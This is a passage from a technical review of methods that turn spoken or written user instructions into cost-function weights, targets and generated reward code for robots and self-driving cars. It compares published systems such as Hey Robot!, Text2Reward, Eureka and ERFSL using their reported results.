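The navigation policy runs continuously, so the robot can avoid obstacles while it waits for new weights. On the robot, the scene description took 9.6 seconds on average, the rule update 5.9 and the translation into weights 3.3. A new instruction takes about 19 seconds to take effect if the pipeline starts with a fresh image. A change in the scene without a new instruction takes about 13 seconds. At its normal speed in the home, the robot would cover about 3.1 metres in that time, which is almost the entire route. If someone walked into the kitchen just after the robot set off, the robot could keep using the weights for an empty room until it arrived.

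A faster vision model would help. In a separate comparison of six models on 70 photographs, Gemini 2.0 Flash took only 2.2 seconds per image, and the paper doesn't explain why the same step took four times as long on the robot. Gemini named the room correctly in 98.6% of the photographs but found only 53.6% of the objects, and the best of the six models found 54.2%. If the vision model misses an object, such as a glass bottle, the robot can't apply a rule about it.

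Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the pipeline may fail when a model hallucinates the presence or absence of people or important objects, because the weights then change unexpectedly. They suggest having several models judge one another's output. They measure object recognition as the share of objects present that the model correctly detects. This measure accounts for missed objects but not invented ones, so it doesn't estimate how often the robot would slow down for a person who isn't there.

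They also expect trouble when a new preference conflicts with existing rules. At present the language model chooses what to delete, and they think the robot should ask the user instead. Such conflicts would be common in households with several people. The rules record rooms, lighting, people and objects, but not who gave each rule. If a parent wants the robot to keep away from people in the kitchen and a teenager tells it to stop taking detours, the updater could treat the second request as the same user changing their mind. Rules also have no expiry date, so "be careful, the floor is wet" could still slow the robot the following week.

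### Other ways to remember a preference

Two driving systems store past interactions instead of rules. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) and *LLM4AD* (2024) combine a spoken command with a camera view to set the parameters of a car's controllers. Both retrieve records of similar situations and give them to the model as a reference. *LLM4AD* keeps a separate memory for each user, so it doesn't confuse the parent's preferences with the teenager's.

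Newer work on driving puts the user's habits into the model's input. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a learned numerical profile of each user with live instructions such as "I'm late for work". A numerical profile could capture habits the user never described, but the user can't read it to find a mistake. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) instead keeps preferences in text files that people can inspect and edit. As in the Bonn pipeline, the stored text informs high-level decisions but doesn't directly control the motors.

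But written rules can lose information. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) tested how well different kinds of memory predicted which room a robot should search first, with 2,480 questions per method across ten households. A language model that read the raw history of sightings was right 85.2% of the time. Two methods that relied on written summaries scored 77.0% and 76.0%, and adding notes to the raw history made no measurable difference. The test covered locations rather than preferences, but the result is a reason to keep the user's original sentence, and the scene in which they said it, with any rule derived from it. The robot could then return to the sentence if the rule turned out to be too broad.

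Several systems also have to revise what they remember. *CarryOn* (2026), a robot assistant with a memory for user preferences, followed revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks while making sandwiches. Unlike the Bonn pipeline, *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) accepts new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones on the cases seen so far. This check protects good rules from careless updates, but it could also delay a correct update when someone has changed their mind, because the old cases count against the new rule.

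Repetition is a poor substitute for such a check. In *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots*, Abaza, Staicu and Doicin (2026) built a memory that turns a model's recurring choices of destination into fixed rules. They stress that a decision can recur without being correct, and they don't claim that the memory has learned human preferences. The same caution applies to reward weights. If a language model always reads "efficient" as "short" when the user means "fast", a memory of its past answers will look consistent even though the weights are wrong.

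Remembered rules can also be tied to a particular place. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each instruction into an object, a side on which to pass it, a speed, and whether the robot may drive through it. A camera and a laser scanner locate the object, and the system writes the rule into the robot's map there. "Slow down near the car" then affects the robot only near the car, while a weight vector affects it everywhere until the next update. "Go through the curtain" lets the robot cross something it would otherwise treat as a wall based on the laser scan. No weight on obstacle distance could express that exception.

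Huo and colleagues distinguish rules that apply to the whole task, such as "keep right", from rules that a particular situation triggers, but neither kind carries over to the next task. The only speeds are slow, normal and fast, so a user can say where the robot should slow down but not how much delay is acceptable.

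## Instructions that tune a planner's cost function

A planner that uses model predictive control (MPC) replans continually, so a change to its cost function takes effect almost at once, without the training that a weight-conditioned policy needs.

Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, use such a planner to drive a model car one-tenth of full size. Without its term for the car's heading, the cost is roughly

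J = Σ [q_v(v − v_ref)² + q_n n² + q_δ(Δδ)² + q_a a²],

summed over the steps of the plan. The first term is the speed error, the gap between the car's speed v and a target speed v_ref. The second is the lateral error n, the car's sideways distance from its intended line. The others are the change in steering angle Δδ and the acceleration a. Each q is a weight.

"Drive smoothly" should raise q_δ and q_a. Suppose the car is moving at 2 m/s on a straight road, the target is 4 m/s, and the planner looks only one second ahead. The cost is q_v(2 − a)² + q_a a², which is lowest when a = 2q_v/(q_v + q_a). With equal weights, the car accelerates at 1 m/s². If the instruction triples q_a, the acceleration drops to 0.5 m/s². Similarly, raising q_δ makes the car turn the wheel more gradually and stray farther from its line in bends.

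### Why "drive at half speed" changes a target

The smoother car still ends up at 4 m/s. After five seconds it is going about 3.5 m/s, compared with 3.9 m/s under the original weights, and both cars are still approaching the target. At a constant speed the acceleration term is zero, so on a straight, empty road only the speed error depends on how fast the car is going. That error is smallest at v_ref for any positive q_v. If q_v is zero, the car keeps its current speed.

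A user who wants half of 4 m/s therefore needs v_ref to be 2 m/s. A designer could get the same speed by leaving v_ref at 4 m/s and adding a cost q_c v², with q_c equal to q_v. But if a later instruction doubled q_v, the car would speed up from half to two-thirds of the 4 m/s target. If v_ref is set to 2 m/s instead, the target stays at 2 m/s when the weights change.

A target also differs from a limit. With v_ref set to 2 m/s, the cost function penalizes driving at 1 m/s as much as driving at 3 m/s. The instruction "Never go above 2 m/s" gives no reason to penalize slow driving, so it belongs in a constraint.

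### Early systems

One of the first systems to connect a language model to such a planner relied mainly on targets. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, combined GPT-4 with MuJoCo MPC, a planner that works inside a physics simulator. Their reward is

R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where s is the robot's state, a is its action and rᵢ is the gap between some quantity and its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty. For the height of a robot's body, for example, the gap is the current height minus the desired one.

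GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion in words, such as how high the body should be and which feet should leave the ground. A second prompt turns this description into code that sets the reward terms. According to the main text, the language model controls both weights and targets, but according to the appendix, people chose the weights so that all the terms had about the same magnitude. The generated code could change the targets and switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

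Yu and colleagues designed nine tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. They generated ten programs per task and ran each one 50 times. They report that the system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model combined ready-made movements. Without the written description of the motion, the generated code often rewarded an open drawer but didn't reward moving the hand toward the handle. One of their measures counts a task as solved if the best of several programs works, which is an easier test than everyday use, where a user would run the first program.

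Most of these tasks specify a result, such as lifting an object to 0.5 metres, so they hardly test trade-offs between objectives. Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of a request that is hard to describe in language. They also tried pushing and grasping on a real arm, where they had to add a term for steady movement because the simulated motions were too fast and intricate for the hardware.

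In *ChatMPC*, Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii (2023) used chat messages to update a controller's specification, so that users would not have to give much feedback. In their numerical experiment, different messages made a simulated robot behave differently. *LanguageMPC* (2023) argues that the predefined weights in car planners generalise poorly across traffic situations. Its language model selects the road users the planner should consider and gives guidance on the next action. The planner's weights fall into four groups, including tracking and action penalties.

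### Ratings, targets and new cost terms

In *Hey Robot!* (2024), Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let the language model change the cost function itself, as well as its weights and targets. They prompt GPT-4o-mini in four roles. The first checks whether the current cost function can satisfy the request, and if it can't, the second writes code for a new one. The third sets the weights and targets. When the user asks the robot to adapt to its surroundings, the fourth describes a photograph from the robot's camera and passes the description to the third.

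Because language models do poorly on numerical tasks, the model doesn't choose the weights directly. It rates the importance of each cost term with a whole number from 0 to 10, and the program divides each rating by the average of all the ratings. The model does set target speeds and safe distances directly. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues found that it chose reasonable values for these, which they attribute to the numbers having a physical meaning. A speed of 1 m/s is slow for a car regardless of the rest of the cost function, but the effect of a weight of 1 depends on the other weights and the units.

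Dividing each rating by the average can cancel a change. Suppose five terms all start with a rating of 5, which gives each a weight of 1. "Be smoother" raises the ratings for acceleration and turning to 7, but the model also raises the two path-tracking ratings to 9. The average is now 7.4, so the weight on acceleration falls to 0.95 even though its rating went up. Two of the ten actual attempts at "Be smoother" failed this way.

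The same thing happened in a test with the camera. All ratings started at 5. Given a picture of a confined space with no people, the model raised the rating for speed tracking to 6, but the average rating rose to 7, so the weight on speed tracking fell from 1 to 0.86. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe speed tracking as one of the most important terms in this scene, but its rating tied for the lowest.

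The model wrote a suitable cost function in 58 of 60 attempts and adjusted the weights and targets in the right direction in 58 of 60. In one failure, it minimised the distance to a person when asked to maximise it. In another, it wrote the safe distance into the code as a fixed number, so later requests couldn't adjust it. Changing the weights took about three seconds, and writing a new cost function took about seven.

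The researchers then simulated a robot in a corridor with pedestrians, running ten simulations for each of six instructions. Every instruction told the robot to follow a path, and five added something else.

| Added instruction | Speed (m/s) | Closest distance to a person (m) | Trip time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 0.22 | 14.1 |
| Drive quickly | 2.56 | 0.19 | 13.7 |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 | 0.15 | 24.1 |
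| You are in a factory without humans | 2.55 | 0.33 | 13.8 |
| You are in a hospital | 1.41 | 0.25 | 23.6 |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 1.16 | 19.8 |

The robot slowed down sharply when the instruction called for care or mentioned a hospital. "Drive quickly" raised its speed by only 0.07 m/s, which is less than the usual variation between runs. When told to drive carefully, the robot passed closer to people than under any other instruction.

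The robot also fell short of the requested 1.5 metres, by 34 centimetres on average. The cost functions that the model wrote for such requests treat the safe distance as a target inside a weighted term, so the planner can trade it against speed and effort. Collision avoidance is a constraint, and none of the 60 runs ended in a collision. A user who says "at least" probably wants the distance to be a constraint too.

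Martinez-Baselga and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real robot in a laboratory with four pedestrians, where a user kept giving the robot new instructions as it drove. They didn't compare the system with another planner or ask people to rate it.

### A small language model on board a car

*Hey Robot!* sends every request to a model over the internet. Baumann and colleagues wanted a car that could work without a connection, so they ran smaller models on its own computer. One module checks about two seconds of data on the car's speed and position against the instruction. If the car isn't doing what the user asked, it writes a correction in words, and a second module turns that into numbers for the planner.

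The second module's prompt gives a minimum, a maximum and a default for each weight. The weight on lateral error can range from 0 to 100, with a default of 20. The weight on steering changes has the same range but a default of 0.1, so the model could multiply it by a thousand without breaking the rules. These bounds exclude negative and enormous weights but still allow a very poor balance. (For the speed weight, the published maximum is 2 and the default is 10, so the two have probably changed places.)

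The model can also change limits on speed, acceleration and sideways force, as well as the margin from the edge of the track. To help it choose, the system searches a short list of hints for those that resemble the instruction. One hint is to reduce jerky motion by lowering the limit on sideways acceleration and setting the limits on speeding up and braking near zero. These limits make a smooth ride more certain than a higher weight would, but a car that can hardly brake is dangerous, and a passenger who asks for a smooth ride still wants the car to stop hard for a child in the road.

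Baumann and colleagues tested four instructions in simulation and measured how far the car's behaviour was from each request. The table compares the planner's default settings with two translators that used the hints. One is Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained on 150 examples from GPT-4o and compressed to run faster on the car. The other is GPT-4o, which needs an internet connection.

| Instruction | Error with default settings | Error with compressed Qwen | Error with GPT-4o |
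|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as far from the walls as possible | 0.7 m | 0.43 m | 0.5 m |
| Follow a speed of 1.25 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Drive in reverse at 1 m/s | 4.6 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Reduce jerkiness | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |

On average, the compressed Qwen reduced the error by 46.8% and GPT-4o by 46.3% compared with the planner's default settings. This is an easy baseline because the planner with default settings never received the instruction. In the reversing test it still drove forwards, so almost any attempt to follow the instruction would have reduced the error.

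Nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from the two instructions that contain a number. Its error fell by an average of 79% on those and 15% on the other two, and smoothness did not improve. Copying "1.25 m/s" into a speed setting is much easier than working out how to change several weights and limits to make a ride less jerky. Before compression, the trained Qwen improved smoothness by 23%, but Baumann and colleagues warn that the results vary between runs.

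Without hints or extra training, the small model, Qwen, did worse than the default settings on every instruction except reversing. Hints alone raised its average improvement from 0.5% to 43.2%, and training raised it to 52.2% before compression.

A test on the physical car shows how the first module can fail to pass information to the second. The car had hit a wall, and the user told it to drive normally. The first module detected the crash, and the second limited the speed to between −2 and −1 m/s, which made the car back away. The first module then output a correction for "normal driving", and the second fixed the speed at 1.5 m/s. The first module's hints give 5 to 7 m/s as the usual range, but its correction didn't include that range.

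Each response from the compressed model took about 5.5 seconds on the car's computer. At the default speed limit of 5 m/s, the car would travel about 28 metres in that time. Meanwhile, the planner keeps the car on the track using the old settings.

### A driving system that asks the passenger first

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, return to whole-number ratings and add a step in which the passenger approves the change. GPT-4o-mini receives a description of the traffic, the current settings, an explanation of each cost term and some general rules, such as lowering the steering penalties if the car needs to turn quickly. It then restates the passenger's intention, rates six cost terms, sets the target speed, and describes the change in everyday language.

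The passenger sees only the description. For "I'm feeling dizzy", the description is that the vehicle will turn more gently and won't accelerate or brake suddenly. The passenger can accept this or correct it, and the planner receives the new settings only after the passenger agrees.

The ratings become weights through the formula

ω = ω̂ × λ/λ̄,

where λ is the rating of a term, λ̄ is the average rating and ω̂ is a constant that an expert has tuned for that term. The constants deal with the difference in units. Lane tracking has a constant of 300 and steering rate has 0.1, so the language model can treat equal ratings as a sensible balance without knowing how the planner measures each term. If ratings run from 1 to 10, as the text says, the ratio between two weights can be at most ten times higher or lower than the expert's. The published prompt allows 0 as well, which would switch a term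 off.

Dividing by the average also keeps the overall size of the costs within a range that suits the planner. The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random variations of the current plan and averages them, giving more influence to those with lower costs. A variation with cost S has an influence proportional to exp(−S/β), where β is a fixed constant. If β is 1 and two variations differ in cost by 1, the lower-cost one has 73% of their combined influence. Doubling every weight raises this to 88%, although the balance between the objectives is the same.

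It also changes weights that the passenger didn't mention. For the dizzy passenger, the model rated acceleration 7 and collision risk 5, and its ratings averaged 5.83 overall. Compared with equal ratings, this raises the weight on acceleration by 20% and lowers the weight on collision risk by 14%.

The experiments used eight requests in a simulated merge into traffic. The table shows six of them, the three pairs with complete published measurements of speed, acceleration and steering rate.

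| Request | Target speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Steering rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 10 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Then: feeling better, drive normally | 10 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| "Be conservative." | 10 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Then: don't be too slow | 10 | 3.26 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| "I am running late." | 15 | 3.53 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Then: very late, please be quick | 20 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

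As requested, the conservative ride was the slowest and the two urgent rides were the fastest. The speeds differed little because other cars were in the way, and raising the target from 15 to 20 m/s did not change the average. The target in the cost function represents the passenger's preference, but traffic can keep the car from reaching it.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say that requests for comfort reduced acceleration and steering rates, but their measurements don't support this. The car accelerated and steered slightly harder for the dizzy passenger than in normal driving, even though that passenger would have approved a promise of a gentler ride. The conservative ride had the same average acceleration as the most urgent one.

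The differences could be due to chance, since MPPI uses random samples and the results give one value per request with no measure of variation. The experiments also included no baseline run without a request, and no passengers evaluated the rides. A newer language model might choose better ratings than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, but it would still have to predict how those ratings would affect the vehicle's motion, given the planner and the traffic.

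The researchers also tried giving the second request in each pair as a correction, before the first change took effect. The ratings were similar, but the target speed differed in one case, where the passenger asked first for a super fast ride and then for safety in heavy traffic. The second request lowered the target to 12 m/s when given as a correction, but left it at 15 m/s when given separately after the first change had taken effect.

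In another test, the car had to let an uncooperative vehicle pass before joining a main road. With settings from a description that put safety ahead of progress, it merged safely but was slow to pick up speed afterwards. A second description said the car had already merged and faced no immediate risk, which was false at the start of the manoeuvre, and with those settings the car crashed. The car succeeded when the system used each description at the right stage.

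Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say the second set of weights didn't prioritise collision risk, but the model rated collision risk 5 and the average rating was also 5, so its weight was the expert's standard value. The main change was a 40% higher weight on speed and a 40% lower weight on acceleration. The car crashed even though the planner also has a very large penalty, which the language model can't alter, for plans with more than a small chance of collision. That penalty depends on predictions of what other vehicles will do, and it is a cost rather than a constraint like the one in *Hey Robot!*.

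### How much to let the language model change

Designers can avoid untested combinations of weights by having the language model choose from a short list. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of Apollo, an open-source driving system, recorded 425 valid lane changes in simulation and sorted them into aggressive, normal and conservative styles. From each group they picked three sets of weights and limits to represent different strengths of the style.

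| System | What the language model sets | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Targets, and which terms are active | People choose the other weights |
| *Hey Robot!* | Whole-number ratings, targets and new cost terms | Division by the average; a collision constraint |
| Baumann and colleagues | Decimal weights, and limits on speed and acceleration | A minimum and maximum for each number |
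| Martinez-Baselga and colleagues (2026) | Whole-number ratings and a target speed | An expert's constants; the passenger's approval |
| Bi and colleagues | One of three driving styles | Sets of values tested in simulation |

Translating a command into a choice of driving style is easier, though indirect commands still cause errors. Seven language models, given retrieved examples, averaged 97.0% accuracy on commands that named the desired style and 82.0% on commands that only implied it. The styles produced different behaviour, with lane changes taking from 2.5 to 6.2 seconds. No drivers took part, so it is unclear whether people who asked for a conservative ride would perceive the result as conservative.

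The drawback is that a style changes all the weights at once. A passenger who wants to arrive quickly but dislikes sharp turns needs a high weight on speed and a high penalty on sideways movement, and none of the three styles offers both. A request to be more aggressive could also make the car gentler. Strength level 3 should be the strongest version of each style, but an aggressive lane change took 3.7 seconds at level 3 and 2.5 seconds at level 1.

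Whole numbers are easier for people to check, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues argue that whole numbers also avoid problems with how language models process decimals. None of these studies compares whole numbers with decimals on the same task.

A language model has the most freedom when it can write new cost terms, because changing weights can't add an objective that the cost function lacks. When a user told the robot in *Hey Robot!* to follow the closest person, the model wrote a term for the squared distance between them. But its code can use only the quantities that the planner receives, such as positions and speeds, so the model couldn't write a cost for noise unless an engineer gave the planner an estimate of how loud each motion would be.

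## Language that writes or conditions the reward itself

No choice of weights can make up for a missing objective, such as quietness for Hwang and colleagues' household robot. If the instruction shapes the reward itself, the designer doesn't have to list every objective in advance.

In weight selection, the reward is w(ℓ)·r(s, a), where s is the state, a the action and ℓ the instruction, so the instruction affects only the weights. A more general reward, r(s, a, ℓ), takes the instruction as a direct input and returns a single number. Researchers first trained neural networks to compute that number. Since 2023, they have also asked language models to write the reward as a program.

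### Learned rewards that take the instruction as input

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, explain why learning a reward can be better than learning a policy. The route to a fruit bowl is different in every house, but a reward for reaching it only has to recognise a fruit bowl. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Each update raises the reward for situations that the demonstrations visit more often than the best policy for the current reward would, and lowers it for situations they visit less often.

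Three other systems, AGILE, LEARN and LOReL, learned rewards from different kinds of data. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues presented AGILE in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). Goyal, Niekum and Mooney presented LEARN in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Nair, Mitchell and colleagues presented LOReL in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021).

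| System | Training data | What the reward outputs | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Ten demonstrations for each of 1,004 tasks in simulated houses | A number for the current view | 36.4% success in new houses, compared with 8.5% for a policy that copied the best actions |
| AGILE | Instructions paired with images of the finished task in a grid world | 1 if the task looks finished, 0 if not | 99.5% success at placing blocks in a given spatial relation |
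| LEARN | 6,870 descriptions of three-second clips from a video game | A bonus for actions that fit the description | 1,529 successful attempts during training, compared with 903 without language |
| LOReL | 3,000 recordings of a robot arm at a desk, with two descriptions each | The probability that the change since the start completes the instruction | 66% average success on five tasks with a real arm |

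The 36.4% figure depends on a planner that had a complete map of each house. When Fu and colleagues gave the learned reward to an algorithm that had to explore by trial and error, success in new houses fell to 8.0%. A reward trained directly on the correct answers reached only 9.2% under the same conditions, so exploration was a large part of the problem. The learned reward also made mistakes. In tasks such as "move the cup to the bathroom", it often rewarded the agent for reaching the bathroom without putting the cup down. A follow-up paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020), reports large improvements over several baselines on Room-2-Room, a dataset for following instructions from images.

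AGILE learns from examples of finished tasks, without demonstrations. Its reward model learns to tell these examples apart from the states that the agent reaches while practising. As the agent improves, more of its states are real successes, and treating them as failures would make the reward less accurate. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discard the 75% of the agent's states that look most like successes and use the rest as examples of failure. On a harder task, arranging blocks into a named shape, the agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

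In this approach, the reward model learns what the agent should do, and the policy learns how to do it. This separation helped when the environment changed so that red squares could no longer move. Success on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%, and training the policy further with the same reward model raised it to 69.3%. But if the reward covers only what the agent should do, instructions can't specify how carefully or quickly to do it.

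LEARN does use descriptions of how to act, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Its network estimates whether the mix of actions so far is related to the description. If φ is the probability of "related" minus the probability of "unrelated", the bonus at each step is

γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel out, except for a constant that the agent's actions can't change. Goyal and colleagues chose this form so that a policy that is best without the bonus is still best with it. The description helps the agent find the goal sooner, but an agent that finds an equally quick route without jumping over the skull loses nothing in the end. The same formula would be useless for "go quietly", where the user wants a different behaviour to become the best one. (Goyal and colleagues report a 60% increase in successful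 attempts, but their own averages give 69%.)

LOReL comes closest to a practical robot. Nair and colleagues took existing recordings of an arm that was still learning and often failed, and paid crowd workers to write commands describing what it did. They then trained a classifier to judge from the first image, the current image and the instruction whether the change between the images completes the instruction. Its examples of failure included recordings played in reverse, so that it would not mistake opening a drawer for closing it. Without these, average success on the real arm fell from 66% to 36%. The robot uses a learned video model to predict the results of many possible movements and picks those with the highest reward, so it can act on a new instruction without retraining.

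Nair and colleagues point out that the classifier can't capture "close the drawer slowly" because it takes only two images as input, and a closed drawer looks the same after a gentle push as after a slam. They suggest training on whole video clips instead.

The reward model by Fu and colleagues could in principle learn how a task should be carried out, since inverse reinforcement learning uses every step of a demonstration. But all their commands had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", and the demonstrations came from a planner that favored early success. The data therefore reflect one fixed preference, for short routes, and contain no language that would change it. To learn a trade-off, such a model would need many examples of the same task done in different ways, with descriptions of the differences. Even then it would output a single number, and a user couldn't see how much speed and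 quietness each contributed to it.

### Language models that write reward code

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a reward function from the instruction, a short description of the environment as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. The system runs the code to find errors, a step that cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy with the reward. The user watches a video of the result and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the code for another round of training.

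Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained policies with generated rewards on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, without any human feedback. On 13 of the tasks, these policies did about as well as policies trained with expert-written rewards, or better, in both success rate and learning speed. They also taught simulated robots six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates from 94% to 100%.

The feedback step can add objectives that the user didn't think of at the start. Someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. After seeing the robot pull the edge, they can say "use the door handles", which protects the furniture. In one test, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up it should be. The robot lay on the wrong side, and one comment corrected the mistake. The researchers gave the feedback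 themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves, so the test doesn't show how well people outside the project would do.

A high success rate can also hide a missing objective. In a door-opening task, one generated reward led to faster learning than the expert's reward, partly because it left out the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. A user who wanted the door to stay still might have preferred the expert's reward.

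*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the review. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a policy with each one and keeps the candidate whose policy scores best on a fitness function, a measure of task success that a person wrote in advance. It then gives GPT-4 a text summary of how the value of each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. When the researchers reduced this summary to the fitness score alone, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

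Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, according to the abstract, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, 24 of the 29 tasks (also 83%) are at or above human level, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds for each environment, generating up to 400 candidate rewards. They used the same fitness function to pick the winner and to measure its lead over the expert's single reward. This fairly tests whether the search can find a good reward for a known measure of success, but not whether it can find what a user wants when no such measure exists.

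One small experiment with a simulated humanoid looked at this. A person wrote comments on how the robot ran, and these replaced the automatic summaries. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people a video of the resulting robot next to one of the robot from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran slightly slower but with a gait that looked safer and more stable. The comments changed the trade-off between speed and stability without anyone specifying a weight.

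### Reading the weights in the code

The weights in generated code are ordinary constants. An example that Ma and colleagues print, for a hand that turns an object to a target position, ends with

total = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty.

A reader can see that rotation counts most, but the constants are only part of the trade-off because each term has its own formula. The spin penalty applies when the object's rotation speed v is above 0.5, and it equals e^(−5(v − 0.5)). It shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. Someone who read only the last line would think the reward discouraged fast spinning, when it mostly discourages spinning slightly above the threshold. A fitness function that counts only correct final positions could easily miss this.

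Changing one of the constants is quick, but the robot behaves the same until its policy has trained on the new reward. For Text2Reward, training took about half an hour per task on one benchmark and between half an hour and ten hours on another, on machines with one GPU and with no attempt to speed up the simulators. A user who says "a bit gentler, please" would have to wait that long to find out whether the new constant was right.

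In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the human reviewer with a vision-language model. GPT-4o first breaks the task into a graph of stages, such as "button unpressed", linked by movements. It then writes a reward for each stage that needs learning. After training, Gemini 1.5 Pro reviews a video of the robot and statistics on each part of the reward, then lists problems with the movement. GPT-4o uses this feedback to change the reward terms and search for better weights. Yao and colleagues report that average success on ten household tasks rose by 32.25%, and that success on four further tasks averaged 93.73%, higher than with expert-designed rewards.

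This removes the delay of waiting for a person, but also the person's opinion. A vision-language model can detect that the arm misses the button, but it can't determine whether this user minds a fast, noisy approach unless the prompt includes the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues' *MAPL* (2026), the method for four-legged robots, is closer to what such a user needs because it scores each objective separately, which keeps the balance between them visible.

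### Searching for the weights from training results

Text2Reward and Eureka let the language model change the reward's formulas and weights at once, so it may adjust a weight when the fault is in a formula. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates correcting the formulas from adjusting the weights. Its test task uses several underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors on request. The vehicles must never collide or leave the area, must reach each sensor before its storage overflows, and should use as little energy as possible.

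The system works in this order:

1. GPT-4o writes one reward component for each requirement.
2. The system tests each component on its own. If it fails, a second prompt asks GPT-4o to list possible causes, check them against the environment's code and rewrite the component.
3. GPT-4o estimates the typical size of each component and proposes five sets of weights that bring the components to a similar scale.
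4. After training, another prompt turns the logs into a short text, such as a statement that overflows are still too high.
5. GPT-4o suggests changes, such as multiplying the safety weight in the first set by five, or combining a change from one set with a change from another. This produces five new sets, and the system returns to step 4 until the results meet the requirements.

Each component needed only one correction. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the method, describes a test in which the researchers deliberately reversed a sign so that the vehicles gained reward for colliding. Checking each component separately found the error. When a Eureka-style prompt showed GPT-4o the whole reward function, the model only produced new weights, even when the researchers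 added that the code contained errors. No positive weight can repair a reward with the wrong sign, so this is a good argument for checking the components first, although the test covered only one planted error in one task.

Step 3 deals with the problem of units, and the results suggest that it contributes most to the method's performance. Starting from those weights, the search needed 0.4 rounds on average to meet the requirements, compared with 1.2 without the estimates of size. Two of the first five sets of weights were already on the Pareto front, one favouring quick service and the other low energy use.

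Xie, Xu and colleagues tested how well the search recovers from a bad start by multiplying the weight on energy by 500. Vehicles with this reward save energy but let the sensors overflow. GPT-4o took 5.2 rounds to recover, averaged over five repetitions. It identified the energy penalty as too strong and first adjusted the weights by a factor of five, then by larger factors when this had too little effect, and by smaller ones once the overflows fell. With the raw logs instead of a summary, it took 6.4 rounds, and the smaller GPT-4o mini took 8.6.

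A simple rule could correct a factor-of-500 error in four rounds if it knew which weight to reduce, because dividing a weight by five four times reduces it by a factor of 625. GPT-4o's contribution was working out which weight was wrong. A comparison system that gave GPT-4o complete reward functions tended to raise other weights at random, in small steps, and needed many more rounds. Each round tests five sets of weights, so 5.2 rounds mean about 26 training runs.

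The search can stop only because the requirements are explicit. The system can check for "zero collisions" and "no overflows", but it has no clear test for an instruction like "be quick, but careful". If two sets of weights meet every limit, but one saves more energy and the other serves the sensors sooner, someone still has to choose between them.

### How these methods compare with choosing weights

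| Method | Can it express an objective nobody listed? | Can a user read the trade-off? | How long does a change take? | What happens when the model errs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing weights for fixed objectives | No | Yes, with the reward definitions | Seconds | The robot strikes the wrong balance between known objectives |
| Learned reward | Only if the training data cover it | No | Almost none if the planner or policy accepts new instructions, otherwise a new round of training | The robot can earn reward for an unfinished task |
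| Generated reward code | Yes, if the simulator measures it | Yes, for someone who reads code | Half an hour to ten hours per training run in Text2Reward | The robot can learn the wrong task |
| Search over weights | Yes, one component per stated requirement | Yes, for someone who reads code | Several rounds of training | Later rounds can correct a weight but not a wrong requirement |

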